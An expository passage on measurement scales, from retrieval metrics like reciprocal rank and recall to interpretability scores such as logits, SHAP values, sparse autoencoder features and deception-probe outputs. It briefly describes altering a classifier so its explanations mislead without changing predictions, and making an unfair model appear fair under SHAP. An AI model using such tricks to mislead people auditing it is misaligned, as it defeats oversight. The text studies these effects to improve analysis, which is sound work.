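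Ferrante and colleagues argue that an interval scale needs equal steps between its successive possible values, which reciprocal rank and most other popular retrieval scores lack. Reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 when the first relevant document moves from position 1 to position 2, as much as when it moves from position 2 to not being returned at all. The exceptions include precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of all relevant documents that are returned).

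The proposed remedy is to make the scores evenly spaced. For lists of a given length, this means scoring every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant documents, sorting the distinct scores, and replacing each score with its position in the order. For lists of four documents, the possible reciprocal ranks of 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. System A then scores 5 and 2, with a mean of 3.5, and system B scores 4 twice, so B is ahead.

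Recall has equal steps on any one topic, but averaging it over topics causes another problem. Precision divides the number of relevant documents found by the length of the list, which can be the same for every topic. Recall divides it by the number of relevant documents that exist, which varies by topic. Suppose two systems each return ten documents on each of two topics, the first with 2 relevant documents and the second with 20.

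| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found on the two topics | 2 and 4 | 1 and 8 |
| Mean precision | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mean recall | 0.60 | 0.45 |

A does better on the first topic and B on the second by both precision and recall, but the means of the two measures rank A and B differently. Recall in effect gives each topic its own unit, so the order of the means can change. Ferrante and colleagues report the same effect in data from TREC, a series of public search evaluations. Precision and recall ranked the systems identically on every topic, but after averaging, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.86, where 1 means the same order.

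To see how much the spacing matters in practice, they reanalysed three TREC collections, with 129, 75 and 72 systems and 50 topics each. They compared every pair of systems with eight significance tests, first on the original scores and then on the respaced ones. On average, the number of pairs whose verdict changed was about 25% (± 11 percentage points) of the number that differed significantly on the original scores. The figure reached 72% for one test on reciprocal rank, where respacing removed 203 of the 285 significant differences and added 2 new ones. Precision showed no changes, as the theory predicts.

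These percentages are easy to misread. The 205 changes for reciprocal rank are 72% of the initially significant differences, but only 7% of the 2,775 pairs of systems in that collection. For recall, one test went from 69 significant differences to 454, an increase of 558%. The overall average of 25% combines figures like this one with many zeros.

The re-analysis also doesn't show which verdicts were right, since, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows which systems truly differ. They do show that the spacing between scores can change a conclusion by itself. The clearest evidence comes from rank-biased precision, a score that gives relevant documents less credit further down the list. In one version each position is worth half as much as the one above it, and in another 30% as much. The two versions put all possible lists in the same order, so only the spacing can explain why,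 on one collection, their rankings of systems by average score had a correlation of 0.95 instead of 1.

### Salaries and search results

Moffat replies that unequal steps are not a defect if there is an external reason for each value. In Moffat's main example, a university pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the steps between salaries are unequal, but an administrator who divides a weekly payroll of $8,250 by ten professors correctly gets an average salary of $825.

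Moffat then imagines a search company whose market research shows that users would pay 1 cent for a list with a relevant document in first place, half a cent if the first relevant document comes second, a third of a cent if it comes third, and so on. If the first relevant document comes first for five queries, second for one, third for three and fourth for one, the company can expect 6.75 cents in total, or 0.675 cents per query, which equals the mean reciprocal rank. On this account, the step from position 1 to position 2 is large because users care about it a great deal. If positions were equally spaced, a fall from position 99 to position 100 would be as harmful as a fall from first to second, which Moffat considers implausible.

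Anyone who assigns numbers to ordered categories has to do so before seeing the results. Conference organisers, for example, often turn referees' verdicts into numbers, from −3 for a strong reject to +3 for a strong accept, and different numbers might lead them to accept different papers. Moffat considers the average defensible if the organisers choose the numbers before seeing the outcome and can argue for them.

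Ferrante and colleagues respond that Moffat confuses meaningfulness with plausibility. The statement that a Chihuahua is three times taller than a Great Dane is meaningful in the technical sense, because it is false in both metres and feet. A good reason for choosing certain numbers does not show that equal differences between them represent equal differences in the attribute. Ferrante and colleagues also maintain that equal spacing is one of the axioms for an interval scale, and conclude that even the professors' salaries are not on an interval scale and cannot be averaged.

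That last step is hard to accept. Dollars form a ratio scale regardless of which amounts a university pays, and the gaps between salary grades do not affect the payroll total. Ferrante and colleagues illustrate a meaningful comparison of means with temperatures of 2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 °C, which are not equally spaced either. The axiom they cite concerns the things a scale could measure, which include intermediate temperatures that no thermometer recorded and intermediate sums of money that no university pays.

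Moffat is therefore right that unequal values do not rule out an average. However, the average salary describes money rather than academic rank, much as the mean football number describes the machine. Mean reciprocal rank describes money only if users really would pay those prices, and Moffat only imagines market research showing that they would.

The respaced scores have a similar weakness. Consecutive places in a sorted list are one apart by construction, but the usefulness of the lists need not rise by equal amounts. If only the order of the lists is known, the squares of the places represent it just as well as the places do, and using the squares could reverse the order of the means again. Ferrante and colleagues describe respacing as a way to obtain an interval scale while keeping the order that each score produces, and do not claim that it measures usefulness better.

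By the end of 2022 the two sides still disagreed about whether an interval scale requires equal steps, and neither had measured how much usefulness a user loses between one position and the next. Moffat points to experiments in which people see two pages of results side by side and choose the better one. These choices can establish the order of the pages, but people would have to compare differences or name prices to establish the spacing. The two sides nearly agree on recall. Ferrante and colleagues discourage scores that depend on the total number of relevant documents, because no common scale exists across topics and respacing is only a rough substitute. Moffat has reservations about these scores because users cannot know that total.

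### Averages and combined data

Flach asks instead whether the average of several scores equals the score of the combined data. In machine learning, researchers often divide a data set into equal parts, test a classifier on each part and average the results. Adding up the counts of correct and incorrect predictions from two parts is the counterpart of joining two rods. Because the parts are equal in size, the accuracy on the combined data is exactly the mean of the two accuracies.

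A classifier's precision on a whole dataset can differ from the mean of its precision on each part. Suppose it flags one example in the first part, correctly, and nine in the second, of which three are correct. Its precision is 100% on the first part and 33% on the second, with a mean of 67%, but on the joined data it is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The F-score, which combines precision and recall into one number, has the same problem. Flach calls arithmetic averages of F-scores incoherent unless someone finds a sensible way of combining tests that matches them. Researchers can avoid the problem by recording the counts for each part and adding them up before computing the score.

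Flach's requirement catches errors that a test of invariance misses. Precision is a proportion and has no arbitrary unit, so comparing two mean precisions is meaningful. But the mean is the wrong number for measuring what share of the flagged examples was correct.

Flach wants to go further and develop a measurement theory for machine learning. Properties such as a classifier's ability or a data set's difficulty probably can't be observed directly, so Flach suggests inferring them from many results, as psychologists infer a student's ability from test answers. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, outlines a similar programme for AI as a whole, combining representational theory with psychometrics and metrology, the science of units and standards. Researchers could start from a relation between AI systems, such as "is at least as capable as", and look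 for numbers that preserve it. Perrier also holds that what AI is depends on how people choose to measure it, which is closer to the operational view. A programme that includes both the representational and operational views would need to specify which one applies to each score, because they support different conclusions.

### What fixes the unit

It therefore matters whether a score represents an attribute that exists apart from the scoring procedure, as weight exists apart from any particular balance. If it does, comparisons among the objects can show which changes of scale are admissible. If it does not, something else must fix the unit, as money does for salaries and the number of test examples does for accuracy. Without a fixed unit, there is no reason to prefer the original numbers to their logarithms or squares, and a claim that one average exceeds another describes only the version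 that someone happened to compute.

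## Scale types of attributions, feature activations and probe outputs

Interpretability papers seldom name the scale type of their scores, so readers have to infer it from how the scores are computed. The steps are the same as for weight, but the facts to represent could be a neural network's output probabilities, its internal states, or only the order in which a probe ranks texts. Several papers prove that such facts do not fully determine the numbers. This section mostly infers the consequences for averages, maxima and rankings from those proofs and from the definitions, using a few lines of algebra, rather than citing published theorems.

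### The missing zero of a single logit

The probability $p_c$ of class $c$ is $e^{z_c}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all classes $k$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Adding $t$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by $e^t$, so no probability changes. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* that $t$ may differ from input to input, as long as it is the same for every class.

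They used this freedom to change the explanations of VGG19, a standard image classifier, without changing its predictions. To every logit, they added ten times the summed activations at the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer. They then ran Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of a chosen output to draw a heatmap of the image. The heatmap for a probability was the same as before, but the heatmap for a logit concentrated on the top left corner, even when the object was a soccer ball or a dog elsewhere in the picture. Further training would not remove the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. This can matter even without tampering, since *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that separate training runs may produce equivalent models with very different logits.

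Many attribution methods are linear, meaning that the attribution to a sum of two outputs is the sum of the attributions. This is true of SHAP values and of the effect of patching an edge. If $\phi_i(z_c)$ is the attribution of component $i$ to the logit of class $c$, then

$$\phi_i(z_c + t) = \phi_i(z_c) + \phi_i(t), \qquad \phi_i\big((z_a + t) - (z_b + t)\big) = \phi_i(z_a - z_b).$$

If $t$ is the same number on every input, $\phi_i(t)$ is zero and the shift leaves the attributions unchanged. If $t$ varies with the input, $\phi_i(t)$ can differ between components, and a suitable $t$ can put the components in any order. The model's probabilities therefore don't determine a ranking by attribution to a single logit. They do determine the difference between two logits, which equals $\ln(p_a/p_b)$. This difference is zero when both answers are equally likely, and its unit depends only on the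 choice of natural logarithms.

Researchers can also remove the shift by centring. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) measures how much each component of a language model adds to the logit of a target token. The model computes that logit by multiplying its final state by the token's vector. Chen, Plaat and van Stein first subtract the average vector over the whole vocabulary from the target token's vector, so the result is the component's contribution to the target relative to the average token. Centring is necessary because adding the same vector to every token's vector shifts all logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged (Lee and Kondor, 2026, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*).

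The same problem can affect a division of credit among output tokens. *Commutator Memory* (2026) calculates each token's share by multiplying its change in logit by a weight. The weights add up to zero, and the paper acknowledges that only the sum of the shares stays the same when a constant is added to every change. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and their logits change by 3 and 1, so their shares are 1.5 and −0.5. Subtracting 3 from both changes makes the shares 0 and 1. The sum is still 1, but the second token now has the larger share.

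A single logit is still a common choice of output to explain. Sarpong and Commey's survey uses the target class's logit for any model with several classes. It also lists the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires functionally equivalent models to receive identical attributions. The altered VGG19 is equivalent to the original if the models are compared by their probabilities, but not if they are compared by their logits. A method could therefore satisfy the axiom for logits and still give the two models different heatmaps.

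### Effects in logits and in probabilities

Someone who avoids the shift still has to choose between logit differences and probabilities. Consider a model with two possible answers, whose log-odds are the sum of its components' contributions. On one input, component A contributes 2 and the rest contribute 4. Removing A lowers the log-odds from 6 to 4 and the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, a fall of 0.016. On another input, component B contributes 1 and the rest contribute 0. Removing B lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.5, a fall of 0.231. A's effect is twice B's in logits but about a fifteenth of B's in probability.

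No formula converts one attribution into the other, because the same 2 logits raise the probability by 0.016 here and by 0.38 if the rest contribute 0. Choosing between them is therefore not a change of unit. The gap becomes very large near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22, although the probability rises by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by 0.01.

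If two components are removed one at a time from the same input, their effects have the same order in logits and probabilities, because both removals start from the same prediction and the conversion from logits to probabilities is increasing. The order of SHAP values can change even on one input, because they average over subsets of features. Suppose a model has three features. Feature 1 alone gives a logit of 1 and feature 2 alone gives 0, while features 1 and 3 together give 4 and features 2 and 3 together give 6. With three features, the SHAP value of feature 1 minus that of feature 2 is the average of the differences without and with feature 3. In logits this is $\frac{1}{2}(1-0) + \frac{1}{2}(4-6) = -0.5$, so feature 2 has the larger SHAP value. In probabilities it is $\frac{1}{2}(0.231) - \frac{1}{2}(0.016) = 0.108$, so feature 1 has the larger value.

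Rankings over a whole dataset change in practice too. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) draws SHAP's summary plot once for a model's log-odds and once for its probability, and the important features appear in a different order. A theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) helps to explain such differences. If $E_k$ is Grad-CAM's heatmap for the logit of class $k$, before the method discards negative values, the heatmap for the probability of class $c$ is

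$$p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k).$$

A shift common to all the logits cancels in each difference. The factor in front depends on how certain the model is. With two classes, it is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when one class has a probability of 99%. Averaging small effects on the probability over inputs therefore amounts to a weighted average of the effects on the logit difference, in which an input that leaves the model undecided can count about 25 times as much as one where it is nearly certain.

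The choice between logit difference and probability can also affect which components researchers find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". They ran the model on an altered sentence, restored one attention head's output from the original sentence, and used each metric to measure how far the model recovered the correct answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. Earlier work had found two heads that push against the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda altered the sentence by swapping names, they detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using the probability. A probability already close to zero has little room to fall,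 so measuring it can miss a component that pushes against the correct answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because a transformer's internal state is a sum of its components' outputs. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 changes the logit difference by the same amount on every prompt. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can change the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the other components. But the logit difference can mislead when the altered prompt makes the model favour the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model then brings the two answers' logits closer together, which looks like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and checking the individual logits.

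Newer evidence favours logits in some cases and probabilities in others. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and generate no text. Such models are often nearly certain, so when either of two cues is enough for an answer, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay planted known rules in the inputs and compared approximate SHAP values on both scales. Log-odds recovered redundant cues more reliably, probabilities did better when an answer required two cues together, and neither was consistently better on natural text. The better scale therefore depends on the question. Logit differences suit claims about what a component adds to the computation, while probabilities suit claims about how often the output would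 change.

### What the baseline fixes

An attribution is measured relative to a baseline, so a value of zero means "no effect relative to this baseline". Suppose a model's logit for loan default is $2a + b$, and an applicant has $a = 3$ and $b = 4$. If the baseline is zero for both variables, the attributions are 6 for $a$ and 4 for $b$. If the baseline is the population means, say $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the attributions are 2 and 3, and $b$ is now the more important variable.

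For this linear model, the new baseline subtracts 4 from $a$'s attribution and 1 from $b$'s for every applicant, so each variable in effect has its own zero. A statement such as "$a$ raised the logit by 2 more for this applicant than for that one" stays true when the baseline changes, but a comparison of the mean or mean absolute attributions of $a$ and $b$ may change. In a nonlinear model, the amount subtracted can also vary between applicants, so even the statement about $a$ can become false.

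The baseline determines what an attribution measures, however, so it is not an arbitrary convention like the zero of the Celsius scale. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses components that recognise a political leader in either prompt. Setting a component's output to zero is a different test, which they consider slightly less principled than using the component's average output, since zero has no special meaning there. A claim about attributions should therefore state the baseline. Once it is stated, attributions to a logit difference have a real zero and the same unit for all components and inputs, so they form a ratio scale on which arithmetic means and mean absolute values are both legitimate.

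Some methods remove this common unit. Chen and colleagues divide each input token's credit by the total positive credit on that prompt, which turns the scores into proportions. These proportions make sense within a prompt, but averaging them over prompts gives equal weight to a prompt where the tokens changed the target a lot and one where they hardly changed it.

### A separate unit for every sparse autoencoder feature

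A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the internal state $h$ uses a feature's activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ only through their product, so for any positive $c$

$$z_i\,d_i = \left(\frac{z_i}{c}\right)(c\,d_i).$$

In the basic design, a feature's activation is $z_i = \max(0,\, w_i \cdot h + \beta_i)$, where $w_i$ and $\beta_i$ are weights learned in training. Dividing both by $c$ divides the activation by $c$ on every token, and multiplying the direction $d_i$ by $c$ restores the reconstruction exactly. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes this symmetry as a flaw in the training objective. Training usually penalises the sum of the activations to keep most of them at zero, but the network could make that penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening all the directions and shrinking all the activations.

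Each feature therefore has its own unit. Suppose a feature for "blue" has activations of 0, 6, 0 and 2 on four tokens, and a feature for "door" has activations of 3, 0, 3 and 0. "Blue" has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, and the higher maximum. Shortening the direction for "door" to a third of its length and tripling its activations to 9, 0, 9 and 0 leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but "door" now has the higher mean and maximum. Dividing by an average over many features does not make the features comparable, because that average mixes their units.

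Other statements don't depend on the features' units. Both features are active on half the tokens, "Blue" is three times as active on the second token as on the fourth, and its top activating examples keep their order. We can also say that a feature's mean activation is twice as high on deceptive texts as on honest ones, because the unit cancels. We can compare such ratios between features too, for instance to find which feature increases by the largest factor.

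A common remedy is to give every direction a length of 1. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) rescales the directions during training and removes the part of each gradient that would only change a direction's length. After training, it normalises them again and rescales the encoder to keep the output the same. Another remedy is to leave the lengths free but penalise the sum of $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, the activation times the length of the direction. Brzozowski and Chung use this penalty, which stays the same when a direction is lengthened and its activation shrinks in proportion. The stored activations still have arbitrary units, so researchers have to multiply them by the lengths before comparing features. For example, activations of 4 and 3 on directions of lengths 1 and 2 are contributions of lengths 4 and 6. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask researchers to record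 how an autoencoder normalises its directions.

Either convention makes the features of one autoencoder comparable only in the length of the vector each adds to the reconstruction. Vectors of equal length can have different effects. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, set a feature's activation to zero, which subtracts exactly $z_i d_i$ from the state and so does not depend on the feature's unit. They compared features whose directions point towards a coherent group of output tokens with features of matched size that lack such a group. Across the layers they tested, removing a feature with a coherent group changed the associated token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a feature without one.

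Two details complicate the classification as a ratio scale, and neither paper on the symmetry discusses them. First, some autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest activations, so rescaling one feature's encoder weights could change which features survive. For these autoencoders, the symmetry applies only to the activations recorded after the selection. Second, the zero needs a justification. Adding 1 to every activation of feature $i$ and subtracting $d_i$ from the constant vector $b$ would leave the reconstruction unchanged but make the feature active on every token. The zero is therefore fixed only if the scale must represent when a feature is inactive.

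A feature's unit is the same at every token position, but its activation mixes two quantities. Before subtracting the threshold, the encoder computes $w_i \cdot h$. If $w_i$ has length 1, this is the length of the state $h$ times its alignment with $w_i$. A state of length 40 with an alignment of 0.2 therefore gives a higher value (8) than a state of length 10 with an alignment of 0.6 (6). Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that comparing states this way is wrong for most modern transformers, because each layer divides out the state's length before using the state. In a direct test, swapping the directions of the states of random pairs of tokens changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths, as measured by the divergence between the output distributions.

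They then trained autoencoders that could learn how much to use the state's length, and these learned to use it only a little. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the best single feature from these autoencoders classified 81.3% of texts correctly on average over eight tasks, compared with 66.7% for the standard design. The standard design did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 percentage points. An older way to reduce the problem is to normalise the states' lengths before training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) did this and notes that every input then has the same importance, regardless of its length.

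### The scale and offset of a probe

A linear probe computes $s = w \cdot h + b$ from an internal state $h$. If it is only used to separate two classes, doubling $w$, $b$ and the threshold leaves every decision the same, and so does adding the same constant to $b$ and the threshold. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) accordingly treats a probe as a direction, normalises its length to 1 and judges it by AUROC.

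In logistic regression, a probe's output $s$ represents log-odds, but its scale often depends on the penalty for large weights or on when training stops. Internal states have thousands of dimensions, and a probe often has so few training examples that some direction separates the classes perfectly. No finite scale then minimizes the loss. For example, if the probe gives every positive example a logit of 2 and every negative example a logit of −2, the average loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.127$. Doubling $w$ and $b$ reduces it to 0.018, and doubling them again reduces it further. As the penalty vanishes, the scale grows without limit, and Sadeghi and Becker note that the direction tends to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

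The offset depends partly on the mix of examples. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a text with state $h$ is deceptive are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{deceptive} \mid h)}{P(\text{honest} \mid h)} = \ln\frac{P(h \mid \text{deceptive})}{P(h \mid \text{honest})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

The last term is 0 if half the training texts are deceptive and −4.6 if 1% are. A well-fitted probe trained on equal numbers of deceptive and non-deceptive texts might give a text a logit of 3, or a 95% probability of being deceptive. If only 1% of texts are deceptive, the same evidence gives a logit of −1.6, or a probability of 17%. A probe that scores texts by projecting onto the difference between the class averages has no such term, and its zero point depends on whether someone centred the states first.

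An uncalibrated probe's scores therefore form at best an interval scale, with one arbitrary factor and one arbitrary offset for all its outputs. Calibration removes both by using labelled texts held out from training to fit an increasing function from scores to observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts with a calibrated score of 0.8 are deceptive. The scores can then be read as frequencies, but only for texts like the ones in the calibration set and with a similar share of deception. Mapping a score into the range from 0 to 1 does not by itself calibrate it. Delaunay found that the "confidence" accompanying each answer of the seven decision models is a fixed rescaling of the top probability and adds no information about how often the model is right.

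### Averages before and after the conversion

Even for a well-calibrated probe, researchers have to decide whether to average token scores as logits or as probabilities. Suppose text A has token logits of −6, −6 and 6, and text B has −1, −1 and −1.

| Summary | A in logits | B in logits | Higher | A in probabilities | B in probabilities | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2 | −1 | B | 0.334 | 0.269 | A |
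| Maximum | 6 | −1 | A | 0.998 | 0.269 | A |
| Median | −6 | −1 | B | 0.002 | 0.269 | B |

A's two negative tokens outweigh the positive one in logits but not in probabilities, where no token can score below 0 and A's mean is close to one third. The maximum and the median each give the same answer on both scales, but their answers differ because the maximum describes the highest-scoring token and the median describes a typical one.

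If the token probabilities are calibrated, their mean is the expected share of deceptive tokens in the text. This differs from the probability that the text is deceptive, which a single token could bring close to 1. The mean logit is the log of the geometric mean of the tokens' odds. It is a reasonable summary if every token is a noisy reading of one property of the whole text, but a poor one if the property appears in only a few words.

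### When AUROC stays the same

AUROC depends only on the order of the texts' final scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them, such as converting each mean logit to a probability, does not change it.

Applying the same conversion to the token scores before averaging can reverse the result. If A is the only deceptive text and B the only honest one, the AUROC is 0 for the mean logit and 1 for the mean probability. For the maximum it is 1 on both scales, and for the median it is 0 on both. The AUROC of mean scores therefore depends on the scale of the token scores, but not on the scale used to report each text's mean. Multiplying every token score by the same positive factor and adding the same offset doesn't affect the AUROC, because the means change in the same way.

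The invariance also requires that the function remain strictly increasing when computed and that the same function be applied to every text. In single precision, the probabilities for logits of 20 and 30 both round to exactly 1, so an ordered pair becomes a tie. If a probe's offset differs between chats and code, adjusting one group's scores can reorder pairs with one text from each group, even though the AUROC within each group stays the same.

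### Comparisons across layers, positions and models

Attributions to the same logit difference share a unit throughout a model, because every score measures an effect on the same output. A head in layer 3 can therefore be compared with a head in layer 20, and one token position with another. Scores that measure effects on internal quantities are harder to compare. Chen and colleagues need two formulas to score how strongly one component influences another. For attention, they use the standard deviation of a component's contributions over positions, since adding a constant to a row of attention scores does not change where the head attends. For multilayer perceptrons, they use the length of the contribution, since the size of the input matters there. They tested each kind of score separately against the damage from cutting the connection and found rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 within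 each layer. These correlations depend only on the order of components within a layer, so they do not assume a common unit.

Sparse autoencoders and probes are usually trained separately for each layer. Even when their directions have length 1, their scores are in units of that layer's internal state, so a score of 5 in one layer need not be equivalent to a 5 in another. Scales can also differ greatly between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average within-class variance per dimension of the internal state is about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.1 and roughly 63 to 84. A difference of 5 between two projections would be large compared with the variation in Llama but negligible in Gemma.

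The units of internal states can differ even if two models behave identically. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models with final states of the same dimension assign the same scores to every output, their final states differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the readout includes an offset. The proof assumes that the states and the readout use all dimensions. For example, doubling every final state and halving the weights that read it leaves the outputs unchanged, but it doubles every projection onto a direction of length 1 and every activation of a matching autoencoder with normalised directions. If the state changes from $h$ to $g(h)$, replacing the probe $f$ with $f \circ g^{-1}$ gives each text its old score, so probe scores can carry over between equivalent models even though the length of the probe's direction cannot.

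*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) observes that models often have different absolute logit scales, and uses probabilities to compare them. If probabilities are what matter, a model with logit differences twice as large is more confident, and the logits need no rescaling. The unit is arbitrary if only the top answer matters, because doubling all the logits leaves that answer unchanged. Zhang and Nanda instead divide each patching effect by the difference between the intact and the altered run, so that 1 means full recovery. This removes the model's unit, but comparisons between models then use shares of recovered performance rather than logits.

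AUROC can also be used to compare models, because it depends only on how each model's scores order that model's own texts. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between models through a linear map fitted on neutral text, and subtracted 0.5, the value for guessing, from each AUROC. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's own above-chance performance. These percentages are meaningful because AUROC minus 0.5 has a real zero at guessing, whereas raw probe scores have no real zero.

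### Scale types by score

The table below collects these results. Its second column lists the changes that leave the stated facts as they were.

| Score and the facts it represents | Admissible changes | Safe summaries | Unsafe summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to one logit, representing the model's probabilities | Adding any input-dependent amount to all logits, which can shift each component's score differently | Difference between a component's attributions to two logits | Mean, maximum or ranking of components |
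| Attribution to a logit difference, with a stated baseline | Change of logarithm base, which multiplies all scores by one factor | Mean, mean absolute value, maximum, ratios | Claims about changes in probability |
| Attribution to a probability, with a stated baseline | None | Mean, mean absolute value, maximum, ratios | Claims about the size of a component's contribution in logits |
| Feature activation, representing the reconstruction and which features are active | A separate positive factor for each feature | Firing frequency, order of one feature's examples, ratios within one feature | Comparing means or maxima of two features, sums over features |
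| Feature activation times length of direction, representing the size of a contribution to the state | One positive factor for all features in the layer | Comparing the mean contributions of two features in the layer | Comparing layers or models, inferring effects on the output |
| Linear probe score, uncalibrated | One positive factor and one offset for all tokens | Order of means, order of maxima, AUROC | Ratios, mean absolute value, sums over texts of unequal length, a threshold from another probe |
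| Probe score, representing only an order of tokens | Any increasing function, the same for all tokens | Maximum, median of an odd number, AUROC of either | Order of means, AUROC of means |
| Calibrated probe probability | None for the population and unit of calibration | Mean as an expected share, thresholds | The same reading where the share of positives differs |

### Magnitude and intensity

A summary from the "safe" column may still not measure the strength of a concept. "This anger feature is three times as active on the second text" is meaningful whatever the unit, but the second text may not be three times as angry, or even angrier. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that researchers tend to think of activation as intensity, but it describes the magnitude as poorly understood and leaves it out of its default method.

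There are specific reasons to doubt that ratios of feature activations are meaningful. A feature can be more active because the state is longer, as Naihin and Stambler show. The usual sparsity penalty also makes active features systematically too small, which Brzozowski and Chung call shrinkage. If the penalty lowered two underlying coefficients of 2 and 4 by 1 each, the activations would be 1 and 3. Their ratio would be three instead of two, and changing the unit would not correct it.

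A probe's calibrated logit measures the strength of the evidence that a text is deceptive, not the amount of deception in it. A trivial lie in a form that the probe detects easily can therefore score higher than a serious lie in unfamiliar words.

To show that a score tracks intensity, researchers would need a separate comparison of the texts. For example, people could judge which of two texts is angrier. If their judgements agreed with the scores, that would support treating the scores as ordinal. As with search results, it would not support claims about equal steps or ratios.

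## What a small average attribution proves

Comparing the mean absolute SHAP values of two features can be meaningful, but a value near zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. The model can use a feature even if all of that feature's SHAP values in the data are exactly zero. Researchers often infer otherwise. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists recent scientific studies that rank variables by this average. One study of physiological age used it to select 20 of 48 variables, and one of wastewater treatment examined only the top four of 32. Most of these studies use the ranking to choose which variables to interpret and do not delete the rest, but they still treat a low average as a sign of irrelevance.

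### The SHAP formula and its average

Let $f$ be a model with $d$ features and $\mu$ the distribution of the data. The usual, interventional version of SHAP needs an output for the case where only some features of an input $x$ are known. It keeps the features in a set $S$ and draws all the others from the data:

$$v_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[f(x_S, X_{S^c})\big].$$

The SHAP value of feature $i$ averages the change in this quantity when $i$ joins $S$:

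$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) - v_S(x)\big).$$

Every size of $S$ has the same total weight, split equally among the sets of that size. The aggregate SHAP value is the mean absolute value of $\phi_i(x)$ over the data, $\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}|\phi_i(x)|$.

The draws for the unknown features don't depend on the known ones. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) points out that in census data this can produce a husband who has never married. The SHAP values of real people therefore depend partly on the model's outputs for people who cannot exist.

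### Zero for every patient

In an invented example, a hospital model has two features, the change in a patient's dose and the patient's ward. Wards A and B have the same number of patients. In ward A, half the patients had their dose raised by 1 and half had it lowered by 1. In ward B, no dose changed. The model outputs the dose change for patients in ward A and −3 times the dose change for patients in ward B.

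| Dose change | Ward | Share of patients | Output | SHAP value of dose | SHAP value of ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | A | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | A | 25% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | B | 0% | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | B | 0% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For every real patient, the output equals the dose change, yet the dose has a SHAP value of zero and the ward gets the entire attribution. For a patient in ward A whose dose rose, learning the dose when the ward is unknown moves the expected output from 0 to −1, because half the draws put the patient in ward B, where the output would be −3. When the ward is known, learning the dose moves it from 0 to 1. The dose's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, which is zero.

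In the published counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane and the two coordinates are the features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed it by linear programming, which works because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs. They required the first feature's SHAP value to be zero at every point of the ring, then maximised the difference between the outputs at two points with the same second coordinate. They could do both because they were free to choose the function's values off the ring.

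Nobody has shown that trained models often behave like this. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) discusses the same kind of cancellation for a causal version of Shapley values, but presents it as a limit on what we can conclude from a zero, not as a common event. Still, training on data from the ring or the hospital would not directly constrain the model's outputs elsewhere. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Slack and co-authors deliberately exploited this freedom in 2020 to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

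### Zeros on the extended support

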